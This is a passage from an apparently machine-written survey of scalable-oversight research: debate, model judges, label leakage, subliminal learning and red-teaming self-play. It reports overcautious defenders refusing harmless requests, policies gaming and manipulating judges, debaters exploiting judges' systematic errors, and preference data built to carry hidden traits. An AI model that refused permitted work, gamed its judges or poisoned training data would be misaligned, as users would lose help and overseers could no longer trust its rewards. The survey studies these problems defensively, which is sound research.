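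Macro-F1 is also biased, because it gives higher scores to a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, even if the judge is guessing. The team later calculated that, in the larger Qwen pairing, a judge that guessed but accepted as many answers as the real judge would have scored 0.498 with debate and 0.487 with consultancy, so the bias explains about one point of the 14-point gain. Plain accuracy also rose in all three pairings, by 7.6 to 10.9 points.

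### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critique instead of just summarising it.

The critic's macro-F1 was compared with that of a judge that saw only the problem and the answer. In the two pairings without a gain, the two scores were about equal, so the critic had little to add. Checking was easier than solving in every pairing, so that alone was not enough to produce a gain. Models that could solve 60 to 74 percent of the problems reached 76 to 91 percent when they only had to check an answer.

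The judge's behaviour also differed between the pairings with a gain and those without. In the two without a gain, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken and tended just to report the disagreement.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so we can't tell from the data whether either would be enough alone. The evidence that judges check critiques is also weaker than the table suggests. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, as one would expect if the judge copied the critic. The team later wrote that the judge was probably often rubber-stamping. That may do no harm as long as the critic is honest.

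The team also added mathematics problems, where debate did not help the gpt-oss judge. The judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.750 when it saw only the answer. It scored 0.682 with consultancy because the consultant's arguments misled it, so beating consultancy does not by itself show that debate helps. In the three successful pairings on code and puzzles, debate also beat the answer-only judge, by 15 to 19 points, which shows that it did help there.

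Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 percent of cases. A single independent critique is therefore the better choice for labelling finished answers, since it takes less compute. Rebuttals may still be useful in training, because one helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

### People and models as judges

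Michael and colleagues cautioned that their judges started with no strong opinion, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate corrects people who already believe something false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

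The human study had 507 participants across five experiments. In the experiment that tested a single judge on the statement under debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate (p = 0.028) but did not change significantly with a consultant (51.3 to 48.8 percent).

The improvement is encouraging, but accuracy started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so a debate that only made people doubt their first choice would also have raised it towards 50. In another experiment, people who read a debate about one statement and then judged a related one were right 58.4 percent of the time, which was not significantly above chance. One person's verdict is therefore a weak label. Confidence helps to identify the more accurate verdicts. Across two of the experiments, 61.3 percent of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0 percent of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of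 100. Only 27.6 percent of verdicts met that threshold, so a developer who kept only these would need about 3.6 times as many judgements to get the same number of labels.

The table compares these people with model judges that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
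| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain (p = 0.044) and Gemma's loss were significant; Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not (p = 0.068). The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, which left little room for improvement. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than people were. But that lead comes from knowing the facts, so it would disappear on questions beyond the judge's knowledge, which are the ones debate is meant for.

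Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3 to 60.1 percent, but left Claude Sonnet 4 at about 51 percent. When Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. The prompt told judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if given strong reasons. A judge that resisted a good argument may have been following the instruction to answer from its assigned point of view.

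Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. This would explain debate's earlier success with stories hidden from the judge, and it fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic no better than the judge adds nothing.

### Juries and systematic errors

A judge can be right about nearly every claim and still be easy to defeat. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Suppose all 625 checkable claims in the argument from the discussion of recursive debate are true, but the judge would wrongly reject six of them. Bob would win about 1 percent of the time if he chose a claim at random, but he could win every time if he knew which six the judge would reject and steered the debate to one of them.

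They argue that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. If each judge is wrong about 30 percent of claims and the errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges is wrong about 22 percent of claims, and a majority vote of seven is wrong about 13 percent. If all the judges are wrong about the same claims, adding more judges leaves the error rate at 30 percent.

Carro and colleagues' panels give this argument some support. When they combined people's verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

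Panels of identical models did worse. Voting among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 brought no significant gain, and seven copies were no better than three. Requiring three copies to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Copies tended to switch to the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. In three-judge panels, a lone judge with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8 percent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7 percent of the time.

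Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from five models, raising accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent (p = 0.006). However, these judges also had different demographic personas, so the mixture of models may not explain the gain. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in mixed panels, which would be the most direct test of the case for diverse juries. Their debaters also defended assigned statements, so they couldn't search for claims that the judges would get wrong. Using models from several companies may not be enough in any case, since such juries didn't reliably beat the best single judge in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

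### Strengthening the judge

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict should be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this without debate in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of ground truth to score replies from 0 to 9, and trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, either directly or after written reasoning. On a fixed test set, the two kinds of judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned reached an agreement of 89.3, where 100 is perfect, and a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason reached 87.8.

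The direct and reasoning judges differed much more in training. Policies trained with the direct judges eventually earned close to the maximum reward, while gpt-oss-120b rated their replies lower and lower. Larger judges only delayed this. Policies trained with the reasoning judges also earned rising scores from gpt-oss-120b, but their replies hadn't become more helpful. The policies had learned to manipulate the judges, and rewriting the judge's prompt several times didn't stop them. One of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1.

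The small judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they may have inherited its weaknesses. But GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, and the manipulation worked on it too. This weakens Brown-Cohen and Kenton's proposal to check the results of training with a more powerful judge. It also shows that a judge's agreement on a fixed test set can be weak evidence of its value in training. The same limitation applies to Elasky and colleagues' labels.

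Another option is to keep training the judge on the debates themselves. A 2026 experiment tested this with an extended version of the pixel game from "AI Safety via Debate". The judge in this version saw 4 of an image's 36 cells. The experimenters varied the agents' strength by having them pick at random from their $k$ best options, a method called quantilization. With $k = 1$ the agent always makes its best move, and with a large $k$ it plays almost at random.

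A stronger consultant gave worse answers when the judge had learned from random cells and then stayed fixed. Across six sets of images, accuracy under consultancy was 3 to 23 percentage points lower with perfect play than with random play, while accuracy under debate stayed roughly level. Debate lost its advantage when the judge kept learning from the cells the agents chose. On handwritten digits, with a judge that could see the agent's proposed answer, accuracy was 94.4 percent under consultancy and at most 94.1 percent under debate.

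In this game, the opponent mainly kept a consultant from exploiting the judge, and a judge that adapted no longer needed that protection. Small image classifiers may be a poor guide to language models. Training the judge also required the correct label for every image. Where nobody knows the answers, a developer would have to train the judge on other questions and hope that what it learned carries over.

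## Label leakage

Label leakage occurs when the label reaches the judge, the trained model or the test set by some route other than the quality of the reply or argument. A judge's labels can then agree with ground truth for the wrong reasons. For example, if every winning reply in a dataset puts its answer in a box, a reward model can identify the winners by the box instead of the mathematics. It will score well until the data include wrong answers in boxes.

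Researchers use "leakage" in several senses. In machine learning generally, it means that the training data contain information the model won't have when it is used. In work on language models, it often means an overlap between the training data and a benchmark. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use it for a judge's bias towards models trained on text from the judge or a related model. The broad definition covers all of these, since each can raise a score without improving the replies.

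### Marks of construction

Some systems choose the label before writing the reply. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) has a policy write one reply that deserves ten out of ten and another that deserves less, and labels them accordingly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, apply the idea to whole conversations, because most existing preference pairs differ only in the last reply. Their system takes the opening of a conversation and has Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice, playing both user and assistant, for up to five turns. In the better branch, the assistant answers the user. In the worse branch, it changes the user's request into a related but different one and writes a good answer to that. The transcript keeps the original request, so the user seems to get a competent answer to a different request.

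Having the worse assistant misunderstand the question is cleverer than asking it for a bad reply, because an off-target answer can still be well written. But the worse assistant works from a different prompt with a fixed output format, which could affect the length or opening of its replies. The simulated user may also respond to the misunderstanding by repeating the question, and a reward model could learn to detect that repetition instead of whether the answer fits. Li and colleagues call the better branch "superior by construction" and report no test for these cues.

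Adding about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 existing ones raised the accuracy of MUSIC's reward model on RewardBench from 85.7 to 87.2 percent. The largest gain was in reasoning, from 78.6 to 82.5 percent. But formatting also reveals some of RewardBench's labels. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that in all of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the right answer appears in a box and the wrong one under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent. The reasoning score includes these mathematics pairs, so we can't tell from it what MUSIC's reward model learned.

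Marks also arise when different models write the two replies. A cheap way to make preference pairs is to label a larger model's reply as the winner and a smaller model's as the loser. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well a single feature, such as bullet points, then predicts the label:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

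Here $p_c$ is the share of winning replies with the feature and $p_r$ is the share of losing replies with it. If the larger model uses bullet points in 70 percent of its replies and the smaller one in 30 percent, a rule based only on bullet points is right 70 percent of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap between their rates stays the same.

A formatting feature can leak the label even when both models use it equally often on average. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 90 percent of its mathematics answers and 10 percent of its letters, and the smaller model does the reverse. With equal numbers of each task, both use them half the time overall. A model that can tell mathematics from letters can still use bullet points to predict the label correctly 90 percent of the time.

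Curci and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, on the same prompts with replies from different sources. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points when the replies came from many models and were ranked by a model judge, but fell by 0.14 when they came from a single pair of models, averaged over several such pairs. Using replies from more models without a judge produced part of the gain for most of the models they tested, so the variety of source models seems to matter as well as the judge.

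An advantage of conversation trees is that sibling replies sampled from the same policy under the same prompt don't have this gap. SPaR does have it, because the winner is always a revision, and pairing Constitutional AI's first answers with their revisions would also create it.

The simplest test for label leakage is to train a small classifier on the replies with the question removed. *Style over Substance* (2026) describes an audit of this kind, using preferences between emotion descriptions written by seven systems. A classifier based on word frequencies identified which system wrote a description 99.5 percent of the time. A rule that always picked the system with the higher win rate in the training data matched 66 percent of the labels, about as many as trained judge models with 7 billion parameters.

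Some faults, such as rudeness, are visible without the question, so a classifier that can't see the question may beat chance even without leakage. Comparing it with the reward model is more informative. If the classifier does nearly as well without the question as the reward model does with it, the reward model probably isn't using the question much. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence of this, as removing the problem statement hardly changed reward models' scores. The test would be unusually clean for MUSIC because its worse replies are supposed to be good answers to other questions, so they should look no worse than the better replies once the user's messages are hidden.

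Training can reduce a reward model's reliance on marks. Wu and colleagues trained one to give a reply and its paraphrase similar scores. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, altering the text then lowered its accuracy by 8.7 points instead of 16.6, although its accuracy on the unaltered text fell from 70.6 to 66.4 percent. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to training pairs whose predicted ranking is sensitive to edits that preserve the meaning. Producing both replies in the same way is better still, because it avoids the mark. In MUSIC, for example, the assistant in the better branch could also rewrite the request first, while keeping its meaning.

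### The advocate's conviction

In a debate, the label can leak through the debaters' tone. Developers tune assistant models to be honest, so such a model may argue only half-heartedly for a statement it rejects. The judge could then identify the true side without weighing the arguments.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured four models' beliefs before having them debate. They asked each model about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, repeating each question five times, and took its most common answer. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the wording changed. Each model then argued both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended the position they believed.

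This fits the worry about tone but doesn't confirm it. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant, so half-hearted writing is an unlikely explanation. The judge may have shared the debaters' opinions, since on average 84.5 percent of its verdicts on a question went to the same side, whoever was arguing. The questions had no ground truth, so the experiment can't show whether the more persuasive side was right.

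A judge that always sides with whichever debater sounds convinced will score well on a benchmark if the debaters usually believe the correct answer. If they do so on 90 of 100 questions, the judge is right 90 percent of the time without checking anything. It gets the other ten wrong, and those are the errors that supervision is supposed to catch. Conviction is also unlikely to remain a useful signal during training, because a policy rewarded for persuading the judge will learn to sound convinced on both sides.

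Honest debaters may also drift towards agreement. In their later study of human and model judges, Carro and colleagues worried that a debater assigned a false statement would exploit its ambiguity until both sides were saying much the same thing, so they required each debater to argue in line with a broader position. For example, a debater who claims that US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s amounted to exploratory research has to keep to the false view that such aircraft never existed.

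The rule keeps the two positions apart but doesn't control the tone. To test for tone, a researcher can report the judge's accuracy separately for questions that the debaters get wrong. A researcher can also have an unrelated model rewrite both sides' speeches in the same neutral style before the judge reads them.

### Kinship between generator and judge

A judge may also favour text from models related to it. For *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against each other.

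The leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student compared with the other judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60 percent of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40 percent when Gemini does. The average is 50 percent, and GPT-4o's 60 percent is 20 percent higher than that. If Gemini favours its own student equally, the score for the pair is 20 percent. The table gives the averages over two benchmarks.

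| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The last row doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased. The score compares two judges with each other, so it would also be near zero if both had the same bias.

The bias was smaller when the judge was less closely related to the generator. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it fell from 23.6 to 8.9 percent when closely related models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, replaced the generators as judges, and to 2.8 percent with older models from the two families. It was also only 5.2 percent when the students were trained with DPO on the generators' judgments of pairs of replies. This DPO setup is closer to how conversation trees supply training data, so the larger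 figures probably overstate the risk for them.

The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier told the three students apart 82.4 percent of the time. In a later test, neutralising the style of the replies reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Paraphrasing did not help, however, when Li and colleagues measured bias against human verdicts. The bias was 17.8 without correction, 18.7 with paraphrasing and 7.3 when they adjusted the judge's scores using a separate set of examples.

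Self-preference is the special case in which a judge favours its own text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains that this is hard to measure because the judge's text may be better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared texts by Gemini and Claude and found that judges did not consistently favour their own model family, but *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour replies from the model they are built on, regardless of which preference data they were trained on.

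A control judge from a third model family helps separate bias from quality. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a procedure that flags a bias only if the judge favours its relative significantly more than the control judge does. The test set should also be checked for bias. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), GPT-4 determined some of RewardBench's labels, which gives an advantage to reward models that learned from GPT-4's preferences.

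A judge's preference for its own text should largely cancel out between sibling branches, because the same policy wrote both. This preference matters more when a developer compares the trained model with a rival model. MUSIC is exposed to this risk because Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training pairs and then judged the conversations the reward model selected.

### Traits that travel with a label

A stranger effect of training a model on a related model's output is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a student on 10,000 lists. The student started as the same model as the teacher, without the instruction.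 After training, they asked the student about its favourite animal. When the animal was the wolf, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that mentioned it rose from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent with the model's default system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation). The share reached 97.9 percent with a system prompt that told the model it was ChatGPT.

The effect was fragile. When the default prompt was present in training but removed at test time, the figure fell from 50.4 percent to 12.9 percent. The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the model's weights instead of LoRA adapters, a small set of added weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, which now seems too strong because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer when all the weights are trained. Transfer doesn't require training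 on numbers either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found it with faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, though it was strong for only two of five traits.

For self-play, the more relevant question is whether a trait can pass through labels alone. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write five number lists per prompt. Another copy of the same model, instructed to love cats, judged them. The winning list was the one whose probability the instruction raised most relative to a neutral judge. After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.47 points higher than a control model's, and 7.87 points lower than the control's when the winners and losers were swapped. For some animals, a second round of training strengthened the effect.

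Ordinary training doesn't subtract a neutral judge's score to isolate the bias, so Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's full score as the reward in standard GRPO. Their student models wrote only invented syllables or numbers. A trait passed from judge to student in 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, animals and text. The effect was small, typically shifting the relative likelihood of two animals' names by a few percent, and the students' choices hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

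In both experiments, the judge scored each text by the probability it assigned to that text, which conveys more information than a written verdict. So far, this supports using a judge from another model family, but not distrusting all model labels. Using a different family may still fail to protect against a deliberate attack. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes preference pairs chosen to carry a hidden trait. DPO training on these pairs passed the trait to different student models, although the pairs looked unrelated to it. The paper also presents a method that can recover a description of the trait from the data.

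### Answers the judge already knows

A judge trained on a benchmark may have memorized the answers and label the debate from memory. In Carro and colleagues' later study, several model judges were right about 85 percent of the time before the debate began. If such a judge is still right 85 percent of the time afterwards, the debate has not improved its accuracy, even if 85 percent is well above chance.

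The usual control is direct answering. Another is to ask the same judge before and after the debate. This also distinguishes a judge that ignored the debate from one that corrected ten answers and spoiled ten others, even though both would have the same accuracy. However, the judge may be biased toward its first answer.

Neither control distinguishes a memorised answer from real knowledge. Researchers can test for this by changing the numbers in a problem, because a judge that remembers only the original answer can't solve the new version. Questions written after the judge's training cutoff are a stronger test.

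### Siblings on both sides of a split

Trees create a further problem when a developer divides the data into training and test sets. Suppose each root, or opening, has ten branches, and each branch independently has a 90 percent chance of going into the training set. A test branch has nine siblings. The probability that none of them is in the training set is

$$0.1^9 = 0.000000001$$

or one in a billion. On average, 8.1 of the nine are there. A model can recognise the opening and recall how its other branches scored.

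The leak is even more direct with preference pairs. If four sibling replies have scores of 9, 7, 6 and 2, the training set may contain the pairs 9–7 and 7–2. A model that has memorised those pairs can rank the test pair 9–2 correctly without assessing either reply.

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, documents leakage in Kirin's earlier work. The task was to use a language model's internal activations to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. Both replies followed the same conversation, so each pair was a tree with two branches. The first version reported an accuracy of 84.5 percent, but its test examples came from pairs used in training. When each pair was kept entirely in either the training set or the test set, accuracy was 61.5 percent.

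Leakage can also push accuracy below chance. A second classifier, which labelled each reply separately, scored 21.75 percent before the correction and 54.9 percent after it. The first score was probably so low because the two replies in a pair share nearly all their text but have opposite labels. A classifier that had memorised one reply's label would tend to give the other reply the same label, which would be wrong.

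Splitting the data by root prevents this leakage, because every branch from an opening then goes to the same side of the split. Roots with the same simulated patient or nearly the same question should stay together too. The split has to come before the first round of training, since later rounds may grow new trees from the same openings.

Even after a correct split, branches from one root aren't independent tests. With $n$ test branches, $m$ per root, the effective number of tests is roughly

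$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same root. If $\rho$ is 0.5, then 1,000 branches in groups of ten are worth about 182 independent ones.

### A checklist of controls

The order in which replies or arguments are presented needs a separate control. Kirin's first version also included an evaluator that read two replies together, and its test always placed the preferred reply first. In a rerun of that test, the evaluator was right 94.9 percent of the time, but only 19.2 percent with the replies swapped. Averaging its scores over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7 percent. Order can also bias debate judges. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 study, when the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying, the judge significantly favoured the second debater in all but one pairing of models. Swapping the debaters'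 sides also matters because some positions are easier to defend.

1. Produce both replies in a pair by the same procedure, and check whether a classifier can pick the winner without the question.
2. Swap any known marks, such as answer formats, and measure how far accuracy falls.
3. Have each debater argue both sides, and report separately the questions that the debaters get wrong.
4. Score every pair in both orders. In debates, have both sides write at the same time or alternate who speaks last.
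5. Choose a final judge from a different family than the generator and the training judge, and compare it with a control judge from a third.
6. Record what the judge answers without the debate.
7. Split the data by root before training, and calculate uncertainty over roots.

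## Loss of diversity in self-play

A preference pair can pass all these checks and still be useless because its two replies are nearly identical. If four sibling replies to the loan question all recommend paying it off at once, in slightly different words, their scores will tie or differ only by chance. A tie yields no preference pair and, under GRPO, which compares replies within a group, no update. It is worse if the scores differ by chance, because the system then trains on a random label.

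How often sibling replies all follow the same pattern depends on how the policy spreads its probability. If one pattern has probability $p$, then $n$ siblings all follow it with probability $p^n$. For four siblings, this is 66 percent at $p = 0.9$ and 6 percent at $p = 0.5$. Sampling more siblings helps only slowly. For a 95 percent chance of at least one reply that breaks the pattern, a system needs 29 siblings at $p = 0.9$ and 299 at $p = 0.99$, and each may need its own rollouts and verdicts.

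Diversity collapse, or mode collapse, is the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few patterns. *PRISM* (2026) describes it in both reasoning and open-ended tasks, where a model repeats the same solution patterns, so drawing more samples helps little.

### How training narrows a model

One cause lies in the preference data. People tend to prefer familiar text to unusual text, a habit that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias. To see its effect, suppose that the reward is the true quality $q$ of a reply plus a bonus for familiarity, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the exact solution behind DPO gives

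$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponent $1 + \alpha/\beta$ is greater than 1, so common replies gain probability at the expense of rare ones, even when all are equally good. For example, if two equally good replies have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, training squares the odds and raises the first reply's probability to 0.69.

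The second factor in the formula narrows the policy even when the data is unbiased. Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds between two replies by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. If $\Delta$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.02, the odds change by a factor of 148, so an even split becomes 99.3 percent to 0.7 percent. Few judges are accurate enough for a reward difference of 0.1 to justify such a large shift.

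Repeated rounds can compound the effect. If the reference policy is always the initial model, the probability of the first reply in the example stays at 69 percent. If each round instead uses the previous round's policy as its reference, as DACT does for its coach, the exponent grows every round, and the probability reaches 77 percent after two rounds and 96 percent after seven. Rare patterns can also disappear by chance. A pattern with a probability of 5 percent has a 36 percent chance of being absent from 20 sampled replies, and a model trained to imitate those replies would have no example of it.

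Sharing weights between the speakers can also reduce diversity, because both then have the same habits. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes conversations between two instances of the model with little or no instruction about what to discuss. In 90 to 100 percent of them, the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most of the conversations had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit phrases, emojis or blank messages. The weights didn't change during these conversations, so training between turns can't explain the convergence.

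Even a mild preference could have this effect. Suppose each message has a 5 percent chance of moving the conversation to a favourite subject, and neither speaker ever leaves it. After 30 messages, 79 percent of conversations will have reached that subject. If each later message instead had a 20 percent chance of moving off that subject, the share would level off at 20 percent. A different partner might change the subject that often, but a copy with the same preference is less likely to. Branches of a conversation tree that began differently could therefore end up alike.

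### How similar the replies are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of language models' replies to 100 open-ended requests from real users in *Artificial Hivemind*. They sampled 50 replies to each request from each model and presented detailed results for 25 models. Their main measure was the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to a request was above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

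Random pairs of replies to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, partly because they differ in topic, vocabulary and format, so comparing against them makes 0.8 look extreme. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison with replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them were above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The effect therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

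The critique also counted ideas directly. A language model labelled what each reply compared time to, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the effective number of categories:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of category $i$. Two equally common ideas give 2, while a split of 90 to 10 gives only 1.4. In 750 replies from 15 newer models, the river appeared in 80.5 percent. The effective number was 6.2, but it fell to 1.9 without the replies that offered a menu of metaphors or none at all. In 2,150 replies from the original study, the river appeared in 90.2 percent. Four replies drawn at random from that pool would all mention it 66 percent of the time, the same as in the calculation above.

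Responses about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so other requests may produce more variety. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so their answers might be similar too, but neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The missing baseline matters little for a conversation tree, because the model can't learn to choose between ideas from sibling responses that agree, whether or not people would have agreed too.

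*Artificial Hivemind* also collected 25 human ratings for each reply or pair of replies, and found that model judges matched these ratings less well where people disagreed. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to an assumption that quality has a single standard. If such a judge supplies the reward, a matter of taste becomes a consistent training signal, and reinforcement learning will then remove the alternatives.

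### Self-RedTeam: an opponent that keeps changing

Red-teaming means searching for requests that make a model misbehave. A model trained to do this against a fixed target gains little by looking further once it has found one weakness. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an opponent that also learns keeps the search varied. In its system, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request and the defender answers it, each after reasoning privately.

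A separate classifier then decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains $h$ for a harmless answer and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $f$ for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses $f$ otherwise. The attacker's game reward is the negative of the defender's total.

| Request | Answer | Defender's reward |
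|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $h + f$ |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | $h - f$ |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | $-h - f$ |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | $h + f$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $h - f$ |

The harmless requests prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything. Both players also receive a small reward for using the required format, and the attacker receives another for preserving the intent of the original request.

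Liu and colleagues compared co-training with training an attacker against a fixed defender. Co-training made the attacks 17.8 percent more varied, as measured by sentence embeddings. Against the fixed defender, variety declined throughout training, even though the attacker started from different requests each time. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 types of tactic, 86.3 percent of those against the fixed defender belonged to a single type, whereas no type exceeded 30 percent with co-training. The effective number of types was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 with co-training. Four attacks drawn at random would all be of the same type about 55 percent of the time with the fixed defender, and at most about 2 percent of the time with co-training.

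The difference in tactics is more convincing than the 17.8 percent figure. Embeddings reflect topic and phrasing, so an attacker could raise its score by changing the subject while repeating the same tactic. Classifying attacks by tactic comes closer to measuring substance, though it depends on one model's labels.

Varied attacks should make the defender more robust, and co-training did make it more robust on most tests. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 74.2 percent of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak. Training the defender on a fixed set of requests reduced this to 51.4 percent, and self-play reduced it to 27.2 percent. Self-play also used 50 percent more training examples, so variety may not account for the whole difference.

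The ablation without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all the methods, yet its defender was often at least as hard to fool as the one with reasoning. With Qwen2.5-3B, WildJailbreak succeeded 31.6 percent of the time against the defender without private reasoning and 51.0 percent against the one with it. This is partly because the defender without reasoning refused more. With Llama-3.1-8B, it complied with only 52.8 percent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 85.2 percent for the version with reasoning. A narrow set of attacks can apparently teach a model to be cautious about everything, which lowers the rate of harmful answers without teaching the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

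### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues support their design with a theorem about a simplified game. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe answer, between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and 0 for a plain refusal. The attacker tries to minimize the defender's average reward. The theorem, proved by contradiction, states that the defender answers every possible prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

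1. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt $x_0$.
2. The attacker could then send $x_0$ every time and hold the defender to −1. Since the attacker can't gain by switching, the defender's average reward at equilibrium must already be −1.
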